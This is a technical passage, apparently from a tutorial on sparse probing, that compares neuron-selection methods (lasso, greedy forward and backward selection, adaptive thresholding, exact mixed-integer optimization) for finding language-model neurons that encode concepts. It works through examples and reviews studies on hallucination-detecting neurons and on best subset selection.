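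A_top and A_bottom are the probe's accuracies on only the top or bottom 20% of neurons. A_none and A_penalised are its accuracies on all neurons without and with the penalty. The score therefore rises with the separation between top and bottom neurons and falls with the accuracy lost to the penalty. However, the search measures the separation without retraining, so it has the same weakness as the first of the earlier tests. On BERT's part-of-speech tags, the separation was 73 points, large enough that changes in it can outweigh a loss of several points in accuracy.

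Next, Durrani and colleagues retrained the probe on the top neurons alone, adding 1% of the neurons at a time until accuracy came within half a percentage point of the full probe's. The four tasks were part-of-speech tagging, semantic tagging (labelling a word's type of meaning, such as a location), chunking (dividing a sentence into short phrases) and CCG supertagging (labelling each word's detailed role in the sentence structure). The sets they needed, with the share of all neurons in brackets, were:

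| Task | Number of labels | BERT | XLNet | Transformer ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 44 | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
| Semantic tags | 73 | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Chunking | 22 | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| CCG supertags | 1,272 | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

These numbers depend heavily on the accuracy target. When Durrani and colleagues allowed a loss of two points, BERT needed only 250 neurons for parts of speech and 698 for CCG supertags. The sets are also much larger than those in most sparse probing because one set must cover every label of a task.

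Durrani and colleagues call these sets minimal, but each is only the shortest sufficient list from one ranking. A better ranking, or a search that isn't restricted to rankings, might find a smaller set. This is most plausible for CCG supertags, because BERT's probe, when given only 20% of the neurons without retraining, reached 75.1% with the top neurons and 71.1% with random ones. For parts of speech, the figures were 90.2% and 28.5%. The penalty search chose a λ₁ of 0.001 for parts of speech and 0.00001 for CCG supertags, so differences between the sets may partly reflect the penalties.

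### What the weights measure in the running example

The five-neuron example shows how the ranking changes with the penalty, the correlations and the scale of the activations. With Gaussian classes and plenty of data, unpenalised logistic regression converges to w = Σ⁻¹δ. The right-hand column gives the weights after dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation over all examples.

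| Neuron | Weight on raw activations | Weight on standardised activations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| B | 1.26 | 1.58 |
| C | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| D | 2.5 | 2.80 |
| E | 2.5 | 2.80 |

For k = 2, both columns select the best pair, D and E, which every filter missed. For k = 1, they select D or E, although B is more accurate alone. The weights describe each neuron's contribution when all the others are present, and D and E are valuable mainly as a pair.

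C shows the opposite problem. It is the second-best single neuron, but its weight is small because it is largely redundant with B. If we removed C and retrained the probe, B's weight on raw activations would rise from 1.26 to 1.5. Adaptive thresholding retrains the probe as it discards neurons, so its weights can reflect changes like this.

Scale also affects the ranking. Neuron A ranks last on raw activations and fourth on standardised ones. Dividing its activations by 20 would raise its raw weight to 3.75 and put it first. Unpenalised weights therefore favour neurons with small activations, while the raw mean difference favours those with large ones.

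A penalty reverses this effect, because a neuron with small activations needs a large weight and the penalty grows with the size of the weight. Suppose we start with λ₁ so high that every weight is zero and then gradually lower it. A neuron enters the probe when λ₁ falls below the rate at which moving its weight away from zero would reduce the loss. With balanced classes and n standardised examples, this rate is n|r|/2 while all weights are zero, where r is the neuron's correlation with the label. The first neuron to enter is therefore always the one the correlation filter ranks first. Here it is B, which enters when λ₁ falls below 0.30n.

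The lasso and the filter then choose differently. D and E enter the lasso next, and C enters last despite having the second-highest correlation, because it is mostly redundant once B is included. D and E are interchangeable, so with real data it is a matter of chance which enters first. A probe with B and one of them reaches at most 81.6% accuracy. Once both have entered, the lasso has selected B, D and E, the best possible set of three, which reaches 91.1%.

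As the L2 penalty λ₂ grows, however, the weights on standardised activations become proportional to the correlations, so the probe ranks neurons as the filter does and puts B and C first. Zou and Hastie prove a related result for linear regression, where an elastic net with a very large λ₂ treats its inputs as independent.

On raw activations, the mean difference replaces the correlation in these calculations. A strong penalty of either kind then selects A first and B second, as the raw mean-difference ranking does.

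| Penalty | Activations | First two neurons | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | raw or standardised | D and E | 86.8% |
| Strong L1 | standardised | B, then D or E | 81.6% |
| Strong L1 or L2 | raw | A and B | 79.9% |
| Strong L2 | standardised | B and C | 77.4% |

An unpenalized probe works best here only because the example has five neurons and unlimited data. With more neurons than examples, many sets of weights usually fit the training data perfectly, so a penalty or some other restriction is needed to select one.

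### L1 probes on chat models

Recent studies have applied the lasso to every MLP neuron of a chat model at once. In the most detailed, *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that predict hallucinations (plausible but false answers). They tested six Mistral, Gemma and Llama models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

For each model, they sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly without declining to answer. This removed cases in which the model was right or wrong by chance. GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that stated the model's answer.

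Gao and colleagues didn't use raw activations. If h is the MLP's output for a token and hⱼ is the part that comes from neuron j, they measured the neuron's contribution as

‖hⱼ‖ / ‖h‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Doubling a neuron's activation and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change this ratio, so the measure avoids one arbitrary difference in scale. But some neurons still make larger contributions than others, and the L1 penalty favours these unless the researcher standardises the values.

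Each response produced two training examples, one averaged over the answer words and one over the remaining words. Only the answer words of false responses counted as positive. The other three kinds of example were negative, to discourage the probe from choosing neurons that respond to any answer or to false responses in general. Gao and colleagues chose λ₁ using the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's score on trivia questions with the selected neurons suppressed. They kept only the neurons with positive weights, which excluded any neuron that contributes less during hallucinations.

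The selected neurons made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of all MLP neurons, depending on the model. Probes on these neurons detected hallucinations on trivia questions with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for probes on the same number of random neurons. They also did better on the other questions, except with Llama 3.1 8B on questions about invented things, where they reached 43.1% and the random-neuron probes reached 50.6%. Random neurons are a weak baseline, so these results don't show that the lasso chose better neurons than a simple filter would have.

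*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of medical hallucinations, also fits an L1 probe to all neurons and estimates how many are needed from the number of non-zero weights. That number also depends on λ₁ and the training data. On trivia questions, Gao and colleagues selected 0.01% of the neurons in Gemma 3 4B, or about 35. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on the same model with a fixed penalty and labels for whole responses, and selected nine.

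Those nine neurons still detected hallucinations fairly well. Given one false and one correct response, the probe scored the false one higher about 81% of the time. A probe with eight neurons did so 97% of the time on biomedical questions, and one with four neurons did so 63% of the time on general web questions.

Cavus and colleagues then examined whether the selected neurons were special. In three runs on Gemma, one for each set of questions, the lasso selected 22 neurons in total. Of these, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. They also replaced the L1 penalty with L2 and took the same number of top-weighted neurons from each run. Only 3 of the 22 reappeared. B and C cause the same kind of disagreement in the running example, where a strong L2 penalty ranks C second and the lasso adds it last. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the lasso had picked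 representatives from larger groups of correlated neurons, and that other neurons in the model carry much the same signal.

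## Adding neurons greedily or pruning them away

Greedy and pruning methods retrain the probe after each step, so they evaluate a neuron by what it contributes to the current set. Forward selection adds neurons, while backward elimination and adaptive thresholding remove them. None of these methods reverses an earlier step, so a poor early choice can make the final set worse.

### Forward selection

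Forward selection works as follows:

1. For each neuron, train a probe that uses only that neuron. Keep the neuron whose probe has the lowest loss.
2. For each remaining neuron, train a probe on the neurons kept so far plus that one. Keep the neuron that lowers the loss most.
3. Repeat step 2 until the set contains k neurons.

Adding neurons greedily takes 32,767 probes for k = 2 in one layer of Pythia 6.9B. At a millisecond per probe, that is 33 seconds, compared with 37 hours for trying every pair.

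The number of probes to train grows with k. Selecting 50 of BERT's 768 neurons requires 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 probes. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, give the total as 37,893, which counts one step too many (51 instead of 50). They ran this search on only six grammatical attributes because of the computation it required. For grammatical number in English, it took several hours on a single graphics card, while probes that needed no retraining during the search took minutes or seconds.

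Stańczak and colleagues train their probes on one part of the data, choose neurons by performance on a second, and report results on a third. The separation matters because each step picks the best of several hundred candidates, and some will do well on any one dataset by chance.

### Cheaper versions

Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids training a probe for every candidate. It trains one probe on the current set and then estimates how much each unused neuron could help from the probe's errors. For logistic regression, the score of neuron j is the absolute value of

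gⱼ = Σᵢ (tᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢⱼ,

where tᵢ is 1 if the concept is present in example i and 0 if it is absent, and pᵢ is the probability that the current probe gives it. A neuron scores highly if its activation tends to be high where the probe's probability is too low, and low where it is too high, or the reverse. The method adds the neuron with the highest score, retrains the probe and repeats. Selecting 50 neurons takes 50 probes.

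The score measures how quickly the loss would start to fall if the neuron's weight moved away from zero. The lasso adds neurons by the same measure, but its penalty also shrinks the weights of the neurons already in the probe. Like the lasso, matching pursuit needs standardised activations, or it would start with A in the running example. Forward selection without a penalty doesn't need them.

Testing fewer candidates also saves time. *Scalable Greedy Feature Selection via Weak Submodularity* (Khanna, Elenberg and colleagues, 2017) analyses a version of forward selection that tests a new random sample of neurons at each step. To select k of d neurons, it samples (d/k) · log(1/ε) at each step, rounded up, where ε limits how much the sampling can weaken the method's guarantee. For 50 of 768 neurons and ε = 0.1, each step tests 36 candidates and the whole search takes 1,800 probes. The paper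 also analyses a version that divides the neurons randomly among several machines, runs forward selection on each, and then runs it once more on all the neurons selected.

### How far greedy selection can fall short

Let f(S) be the improvement from using the neurons in S instead of none, such as the reduction in training loss. The function f is submodular if a neuron never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. If f is submodular, then by a classical result forward selection, which is greedy, achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the improvement from the best set of the same size.

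Sparse probes can violate this condition. In the running example, E adds 1 to the squared separation on its own but 4 when D is already in the set. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, therefore introduced the submodularity ratio, which measures how far a function departs from the condition:

γ = min over L and S of Σ_{j∈S} [f(L ∪ {j}) − f(L)] / [f(L ∪ S) − f(L)].

L can be any subset of the neurons that greedy selection chose, including the empty set, and S can be any set of up to k neurons outside L. The numerator adds up what the neurons in S contribute separately, and the denominator is what they contribute together. Das and Kempe prove that, for linear regression, forward selection achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible value of f. *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues, 2016) extends the result to other models,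 including logistic regression.

In the running example, with k = 2 and squared separation as f, D and E have the lowest ratio. They contribute 1 each separately and 5 together, so γ = 2/5 = 0.4, and forward selection is guaranteed at least 33% of the best pair's squared separation. It does better than that here, choosing B and then D or E for a squared separation of 3.25, which is 65% of the best pair's 5.

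γ is hard to calculate for thousands of neurons, but for linear regression, Das and Kempe show that it is at least the smallest eigenvalue found in any correlation matrix of 2k neurons. This eigenvalue is close to zero if one neuron is nearly a weighted sum of the others. A single pair with a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 0.1 or less, and a γ of 0.1 guarantees only 9.5%.

The eigenvalue is often too pessimistic, because redundant neurons lower it. B and C have squared separations of 2.25 and 1.96 on their own but only 2.26 together, so their ratio is 1.86. Redundant neurons like these don't hurt greedy selection, but it can miss complementary ones like D and E. In Das and Kempe's experiments, the correlation matrices were close to singular, but the submodularity ratio was considerably larger than the eigenvalues suggested.

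For logistic regression, Elenberg and colleagues show that γ is at least m/M, where m and M are the smallest and largest curvatures of the log-likelihood over sparse sets of weights. An example that the probe assigns probability p adds curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. If a few neurons detect a concept almost perfectly, m can be very small, so the guarantee becomes weak in the cases where sparse probes work best. Adding a small L2 penalty raises m and so strengthens the guarantee.

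Despite these limits, forward selection has a stronger guarantee than filters do. Elenberg and colleagues show that taking the k best single neurons achieves at least γ/k of the best improvement. With γ = 0.4 and k = 8, that is 5%, compared with 33% for forward selection. Matching pursuit achieves at least 1 − e^(−m/M) of the best improvement, which is never a better guarantee than forward selection's because m/M is at most γ.

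Selecting more than k neurons can also make up for early mistakes. After r steps, forward selection achieves at least a fraction 1 − e^(−γr/k) of what the best k neurons achieve, although γ can fall as the set grows. In the running example, the third step completes the set B, D and E, which beats every pair. If we then drop the neuron whose removal hurts least, B goes and the best pair, D and E, remains. Forward-backward methods combine such additions and removals. According to Elenberg and colleagues, these methods can recover the best set under certain conditions, including that its smallest weight is not too small.

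### Backward elimination

Backward elimination starts with a probe on all the neurons. At each step, it trains one probe per remaining neuron, leaving that neuron out, and then permanently removes the neuron whose absence increases the loss least. Reducing BERT's 768 neurons to 50 takes 768 + 767 + … + 51 = 294,021 probes, about eight times as many as forward selection, and most of them have several hundred inputs.

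The advantage of backward elimination is that every neuron starts with its partners present. In the running example, it removes C, then A, then B, and keeps D and E. Its weakness is at k = 1, where it has to choose D or E because it has already removed B.

| k | Forward selection | Backward elimination | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, 77.3% | D or E, 69.1% | B, 77.3% |
| 2 | B with D or E, 81.6% | D and E, 86.8% | D and E, 86.8% |
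| 3 | B, D and E, 91.1% | B, D and E, 91.1% | B, D and E, 91.1% |
| 4 | A, B, D and E, 91.9% | A, B, D and E, 91.9% | A, B, D and E, 91.9% |

Each method makes one mistake here. A method that only adds or only removes neurons cannot avoid both mistakes, because each of its smaller sets is contained in its larger ones, and the best pair does not contain B, the best single neuron.

The theory does not settle whether adding or removing neurons is better. *Good Subnetworks Provably Exist* (2020) argues that forward selection has guarantees that backward elimination lacks. But it studies pruning a network, where forward selection may choose the same neuron several times to give it more influence. A linear probe gains nothing from a repeated neuron, because it can increase that neuron's weight instead, so this part of the argument does not apply. *Feature Selection via Mutual Information* (2019)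 is more favourable to backward elimination. It describes a version that removes the variable that provides the least information about the label given the remaining variables, and suggests that this limits the prediction error.

### Adaptive thresholding

Gurnee and colleagues propose adaptive thresholding, a faster form of pruning for sparse probes. It starts with all the neurons in a layer or, as in their experiments, the 1,024 with the largest mean difference. The researcher chooses a schedule of decreasing set sizes, k₁ > k₂ > … > k_T. Each step removes the neurons with the smallest weights, often many at once, so it needs only one probe.

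```
S = starting set of neurons
train an elastic-net logistic probe on S
for t = 1, 2, ..., T:
    S = the k_t neurons in S with the largest absolute weights
    retrain the probe on S
    save S and the probe's F1 on held-out data
```

One pass covers a whole range of k because each probe's F1 is the result for the current set size, and its weights determine the next, smaller set. Halving a set of 1,024 neurons until one remains takes only 11 probes, including the initial one, while forward selection of 256 neurons from the same 1,024 would take 229,504 probes. The lasso doesn't control k directly, so the researcher has to adjust λ₁ until the probe has the right number of non-zero weights.

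Gurnee and colleagues recommend adaptive thresholding for studies that compare many values of k and have the compute for a more expensive method than mean-difference ranking. They used it to reduce k from 256 to 1 for every concept in all seven Pythia models, then compared the curves of F1 against k. On average, larger models represented a concept with fewer neurons. This trend was clear for programming languages and facts about people, but the curves for parts of speech and compound words changed little with model size.

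Such a curve depends on the selection method as well as the model. If pruning removes a useful neuron at k = 64, every point at smaller k may be too low, which can look like evidence that the model spreads the concept over many neurons. The point at k = 1 is the easiest to check, because testing all 1,024 neurons separately takes only 1,024 small probes.

### When small weights mislead

In the running example, adaptive thresholding on standardised activations removes the neurons in the same order as backward elimination if it removes one at a time with little or no penalty. But a small weight doesn't always mean that a neuron is dispensable. With Gaussian classes, removing neuron j and retraining the probe reduces the squared separation by

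wⱼ² · vⱼ,

where vⱼ is the part of the neuron's variance within a class that the other neurons in the set cannot predict. Backward elimination in effect compares this whole product, while adaptive thresholding compares only the weights. A neuron that closely resembles another can have a fairly large weight but a tiny vⱼ, so losing it costs almost nothing.

If the neurons are uncorrelated, pruning by weight offers little advantage over a correlation filter. *Lottery Tickets in Linear Models* (2020) studies linear regression in which the smallest weight is repeatedly removed. Under certain assumptions about the inputs, this procedure removes the inputs least aligned with the labels. If the inputs are standardised, these are the ones a correlation filter ranks last.

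A second constructed example shows how pruning can fail when some neurons are near-copies. Three neurons, P1, P2 and P3, each have a mean difference of 2, and any two of them have a correlation of 0.95 within each class. Two others, Q1 and Q2, each have a mean difference of 1 and are uncorrelated with every other neuron. All five have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The best pair is one P and one Q, with a squared separation of 4 + 1 = 5.

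With no penalty, the probe on all five neurons gives each P a weight of 2/(1 + 2 × 0.95) = 0.69 and each Q a weight of 1. Any P neuron alone would receive a weight of 2, but here the three share that weight. A schedule that goes straight from five neurons to two therefore keeps Q1 and Q2 and discards every P, although each P is a better detector than Q1 and Q2 together.

Removing one neuron at a time avoids this mistake but leads to another. After the method removes the first P neuron, the weights of the other two rise to 1.03, just above the weights of Q1 and Q2, which are 1. The method then removes both Q neurons and keeps the two P neurons, which are near-copies of each other. Standardising the activations changes the weights but not which neurons the method removes.

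| Method | Selected pair | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning by weight, from five neurons to two at once | Q1 and Q2 | 76.0% |
| Pruning by weight, one neuron at a time | two P neurons | 84.4% |
| Backward elimination | one P and one Q | 86.8% |
| Forward selection | one P and one Q | 86.8% |

Adding a penalty does not fix the one-step cut. The three P neurons are interchangeable, so with unlimited data they receive equal weights under any mixture of L1 and L2. Q1 and Q2 also receive the same weight as each other. The top two neurons are therefore both P or both Q, unless all five weights tie. In real data, the near-copies differ slightly by chance, so an L1 penalty may concentrate the weight on one of them, which would help.

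Even a successful search leaves out two of the P neurons, so the result should not be read as a complete list of the neurons that carry the concept. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that sparse probes can miss important neurons that are redundant in the dataset, and suggest iterative pruning to find them all.

How often these failures occur in language models is unknown. Gurnee and colleagues prefer adaptive thresholding to a single ranking and state that using the earlier probes improves the selection. They published no test of this, and their table comparing selection methods on the Pythia models leaves out adaptive thresholding.

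## Solving the k-neuron problem exactly with mixed-integer optimization

Greedy addition and pruning can miss the best set because they never reverse an earlier step. An exact method can return any set of k neurons, and if it runs to completion, it proves that no other set has a lower training loss. Gurnee and colleagues call their exact method optimal sparse probing (OSP) and take its algorithm from Bertsimas and colleagues' work on sparse classification.

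The running example is small enough to check every pair:

| Pair | Squared separation | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| D and E | 5.00 | 86.8% |
| B and D, or B and E | 3.25 | 81.6% |
| C and D, or C and E | 2.96 | 80.5% |
| A and B | 2.81 | 79.9% |
| A and C | 2.52 | 78.6% |
| B and C | 2.26 | 77.4% |
| A and D, or A and E | 1.56 | 73.4% |

D and E perform best by a wide margin. With thousands of neurons, an exact method must rule out most sets without training a probe on them, so it needs a lower bound on the loss of sets it hasn't tried.

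### One switch for each neuron

Bertsimas and colleagues give each neuron j a variable sⱼ, which is 1 if the probe may use the neuron and 0 if it may not. The limit on the number of neurons becomes Σⱼ sⱼ ≤ k. For a fixed choice of switches s, the lowest loss a probe can reach is

c(s) = min over w and b of Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, w·xᵢ + b) + (1/2γ) Σⱼ wⱼ², with wⱼ = 0 wherever sⱼ = 0.

The second term is a ridge penalty, which gets weaker as γ grows. Calculating c(s) only requires training an ordinary probe on the selected neurons. The remaining task is to find the s with the lowest c(s). This is a mixed-integer problem, in which some variables (the switches) must be whole numbers and others (the weights) need not be.

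### A lower bound from every trained probe

The lower bound comes from duality, a standard technique that turns a minimisation into a maximisation with the same answer. Bertsimas and colleagues treat each example's total uᵢ as a free variable and attach a multiplier αᵢ to the requirement that uᵢ = w·xᵢ + b. The minimisation then splits into three separate parts:

- The part for uᵢ gives −ℓ̂(yᵢ, αᵢ), where ℓ̂(y, α) is the largest value of uα − ℓ(y, u) over all u.
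- The part for the weights gives −(γ/2)(Xⱼ·α)² for each selected neuron, where Xⱼ is the list of neuron j's activations on all n examples. The best weight is wⱼ = −γ Xⱼ·α.
- The part for the constant b has a finite minimum only if the multipliers add up to zero.

Together these give

c(s) = max over α of [ −Σᵢ ℓ̂(yᵢ, αᵢ) − (γ/2) Σⱼ sⱼ (Xⱼ·α)² ], with Σᵢ αᵢ = 0.

The two sides are equal because the loss is convex. For any fixed α, the expression in brackets is linear in the switches s. Since c(s) is the maximum of these linear functions over α, it is convex. Its slope in the direction of neuron j is −(γ/2)(Xⱼ·α)², where α is the value that attains the maximum for the current s.

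A convex function never falls below its tangents. Training a probe on one set s therefore gives a lower bound for every other set s′:

c(s′) ≥ c(s) − (γ/2) Σⱼ (s′ⱼ − sⱼ)(Xⱼ·α)².

For logistic loss, the best αᵢ is the probe's predicted probability of the concept minus the true label (1 or 0). Xⱼ·α is then the matching-pursuit score gⱼ from the previous section with its sign reversed. Its square, multiplied by γ/2, is an upper bound on how much adding neuron j could reduce the penalised loss. The αᵢ come from the trained probe, so finding the slopes takes almost no extra computation.

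### Alternating between two problems

The algorithm collects these bounds, which are called cutting planes or cuts, until they rule out every better set:

1. Train a probe on a starting set, such as the one the lasso selects, and record its loss and its cut.
2. Solve the master problem. For each set of at most k neurons, take the highest of its lower bounds so far, and find the set for which this value is lowest. That value is a lower bound on the loss of every permitted set.
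3. Train a probe on the chosen set and add its cut.
4. Stop if the lower bound has reached the lowest loss found so far. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The search must end, because there are finitely many sets and the bound on any set already tried equals its actual loss. (The published pseudocode has the inequality in its stopping rule reversed, so that the loop would end while the lower bound was still below the loss.)

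Here is the full search for the best pair in the running example. To keep the arithmetic simple, it uses standardised activations, unlimited data, γ = 2 and the squared loss ½(y − u)², averaged over the examples. It starts with B and C, the pair the correlation filter selects.

| Probe | Pair | Loss c(s) | Lowest loss so far | Lower bound for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B and C | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.182 |
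| 2 | D and E | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.267 |
| 3 | B and D | 0.340 | 0.336 | 0.267 |
| 4 | B and E | 0.340 | 0.336 | 0.307 |
| 5 | A and B | 0.356 | 0.336 | 0.315 |
| 6 | A and D | 0.402 | 0.336 | 0.315 |
| 7 | A and E | 0.402 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Under the cut from the first probe, D and E can each reduce the loss by at most 0.103, while switching off B and C adds back 0.029 in total. The bound for D and E is therefore 0.358 + 0.029 − 0.205 = 0.182, the lowest for any pair, so the algorithm tries them next. They are the best pair, but proving this takes five more probes. The cuts rule out the other three pairs (A and C, C and D, and C and E) without a probe.

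Commercial solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX can add cuts during a single branch-and-bound search, which is faster than solving a new master problem from scratch in every round. Branch and bound divides the possible sets of neurons into those that contain a given neuron and those that don't, keeps dividing these groups, and discards any group whose lower bound on the loss exceeds the lowest loss found so far.

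The cuts can also save work when a study compares several values of k. Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2019) point out in *Sparse Regression* that c(s) doesn't depend on k, so the cuts from one search remain valid in the next.

### The optimality gap and what a timeout leaves

At any point in the search, the best possible loss lies between the lower bound and the lowest loss found. The relative optimality gap is the difference between the two divided by the lowest loss found. After the second probe in the example, it is (0.336 − 0.267)/0.336, or about 20%. D and E are already the best pair at that point, but if the search stopped there, we would know only that no other pair could lower the loss by more than about 20%.

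A solver that reaches its time limit therefore returns a set and a gap. The set may be optimal, but the solver hasn't proved it. In a test with 1,000 variables, Bertsimas and colleagues found that their algorithm reached the optimal solution quickly and spent much of its time raising the lower bound. Their 2019 study used time limits of 60 seconds for regression and 180 seconds for classification. Gurnee and colleagues also stopped OSP after a minute. It often reached that limit at larger k, so many of its "optimal" sets were not proved optimal.

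Exact optimization can be much faster with more examples. In a test with 1,000 variables, 30 of which determined the label, sparse logistic regression needed thousands of cuts on small samples and reached a three-minute limit. It needed fewer than twenty cuts and finished in seconds when it had more than about a thousand examples. More data makes each probe slower to train, but it also makes the best set easier to distinguish from the others.

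A weaker ridge penalty slows the search. The slopes contain a factor of γ, which grows as the penalty weakens, so the cuts become steeper and the bounds on distant sets become looser. If γ were 100 instead of 2 in the running example, the first cut would give D and E a lower bound of about −7.9, which is useless because a squared loss cannot be negative. Dedieu, Hazimeh and Mazumder (2020) comment in *Learning Sparse Classifiers* that the cutting-plane method for classification appears to need a fairly strong ridge penalty to work well.

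### What the certificate covers

A completed search proves that the selected set of k neurons has the lowest penalised training loss, to within a small tolerance. The proof applies only to the chosen loss function, penalty strength and candidate neurons.

OSP trains a support vector machine, a linear classifier that uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yu) rather than the logistic loss. The hinge loss is zero once an example is on the correct side by a sufficient margin. Another set of neurons could therefore have a lower logistic loss after refitting than the set OSP certifies as optimal. Another set could also make fewer classification errors, because the number of errors is not a convex loss, and Bertsimas and colleagues show that their duality argument fails for it.

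The penalty strength can change which pair the solver selects, even in the running example. With the squared loss, D and E are the best pair only if γ is above about 1.6. At γ = 1, where the penalty is stronger, an exact solver would certify B paired with either D or E as optimal. D and E need larger weights than that pair to cancel each other's noise, and a strong penalty discourages large weights. After refitting without a penalty, the certified pair would reach 81.6% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for D and E. A strong penalty therefore can favour a worse set, even though it speeds up the proof of optimality. Gurnee and colleagues report that OSP's penalty often had to be fairly high for the search to converge quickly.

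The certificate also applies only to the candidate neurons. If a mean-difference filter keeps only A, B and C, an exact solver can prove that A and B are the best pair among those three. OSP chose from the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference in each layer, so its certificates don't prove that its choices were the best in the whole layer.

The optimality certificate doesn't show whether the language model uses the selected neurons, because the solver receives only activations and labels. It also doesn't guarantee the highest accuracy on new data, because the set that fits the training data best may do so partly by chance.

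### The dispute over whether exact selection pays

Statisticians have debated this last problem in linear regression, where they call the exact method best subset selection. In 2016, Bertsimas, King and Mazumder reported simulations in which best subset selection generally predicted better than forward selection and the lasso. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, repeated and extended the simulations and reached a different conclusion.

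Much of the disagreement concerns the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the variance of the true prediction divided by the variance of the noise. The earlier simulations used ratios from about 2 to 10. At a ratio of 6, a perfect model explains 86% of the variation in the target, which Hastie and colleagues call unheard of in noisy observational data. They consider 20% (a ratio of 0.25) more typical. They tested ten ratios from 0.05 to 6.

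Their data came from Gaussian variables whose correlation falls with their distance in the list. The designs had:

- 100 examples and 10 variables, 5 of them relevant;
- 500 examples and 100 variables, 5 of them relevant;
- 50 examples and 1,000 variables, 5 of them relevant;
- 100 examples and 1,000 variables, 10 of them relevant.

One pattern of true weights also gave the remaining variables small effects that shrank rapidly from one variable to the next. Hastie and colleagues tuned every method on a separate validation set and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

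The lasso predicted better than best subset selection when the data were noisy, but worse when the signal was strong. In one set of results, with moderate correlation, the two methods performed equally well at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.22 with 10 variables and about 0.42 with 100 variables. With 1,000 variables, best subset selection often did not outperform the lasso even at a ratio of 6. The lasso shrinks the weights, which makes predictions more stable in noisy data but adds error when the signal is clear.

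Forward selection did about as well as best subset selection throughout. It had done poorly in the 2016 simulations because Bertsimas, King and Mazumder chose its number of variables with AIC, a formula based on training fit and model size, but tuned the other methods on validation data. With 500 examples and 100 variables, forward selection took 0.8 seconds to produce its sets of up to 50 variables, while best subset selection took about two hours.

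The best method overall was a relaxed lasso, which uses the lasso to select variables and then partly or fully undoes the shrinkage of their coefficients. It did as well as the lasso on noisy data and as well as best subset selection when the signal was strong. Selecting neurons with an L1 penalty and then refitting a probe on them is close to the fully relaxed version, so the ordinary lasso's results understate what L1 selection can achieve in sparse probing.

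Hastie and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in these results. They gave the solver three minutes per set size, and it proved only about 18 of 50 solutions optimal with 100 variables and fewer than two with 1,000 variables, including the trivial one-variable case. Best subset selection might have done better at high ratios with more time.

The 2019 study by Bertsimas and colleagues put more weight on how many of the true variables each method found and how many irrelevant ones it added. It used larger problems than Hastie and colleagues did, and its exact method included a ridge penalty:

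| Signal-to-noise ratio | Variables | True variables |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 10 |

When every method received the correct number of variables, the exact method was slightly more accurate overall than the others. Strong correlation between variables greatly harmed the lasso and elastic net but barely affected the exact method. As in the other study, noise narrowed the differences between methods.

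When the methods had to choose the number of variables themselves, the elastic net was the first to find all the true ones as the sample grew. However, at least 80% of the variables that lasso-based methods returned were irrelevant. The exact method returned far fewer irrelevant variables, although the elastic net appeared to do better when both noise and correlation were high. This study left out forward selection and the relaxed lasso, the two most serious competitors in Hastie and colleagues' results.

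Despite their different conclusions, the two sides therefore agree that exact selection does best when the signal is clear and needs some shrinkage when the data are noisy. Dedieu and colleagues make the same point and combine a limit on the number of variables with an L1 or L2 penalty. The exact method looks better when judged by how many true variables it finds than by how well it predicts, but nobody can count these in a language model.

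For a rough comparison with probes, suppose the two classes are balanced and Gaussian. A probe's signal-to-noise ratio is then Δ²/4, and its accuracy is Φ(√SNR). Ratios of 0.05, 1 and 6 correspond to accuracies of 59%, 84% and 99%. A probe with 95% accuracy has a ratio of about 2.7, which Hastie and colleagues would consider rare in their field. So probes for easy concepts are in the range where best subset selection tends to beat the ordinary lasso, given enough examples. This doesn't show that it would also beat forward selection or a refitted lasso.

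Neither set of simulations is good evidence about pairs like D and E. In Hastie and colleagues' designs, no correlations or true weights are negative, so no relevant variable makes another look less useful than it is. Bertsimas and colleagues use weights of both signs but scatter the true variables at random among thousands. Even at their stronger correlation setting of 0.7, two variables ten places apart have a correlation of only 0.03, so most true variables are almost uncorrelated. If language models contain many complementary neurons, exact selection could help more than these simulations suggest.

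Results on real data are also inconclusive. Bertsimas and colleagues used sparse logistic regression to distinguish two types of tumour from the activity of 14,858 genes in 1,145 lung cancer patients. Their exact method selected 50 genes and reached an AUC (the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one) of 0.982. The lasso selected 171 genes and reached 0.987. The exact model is easier to study, but the comparison doesn't show which method would choose the better set of 50 genes.

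### Faster solvers and larger problems

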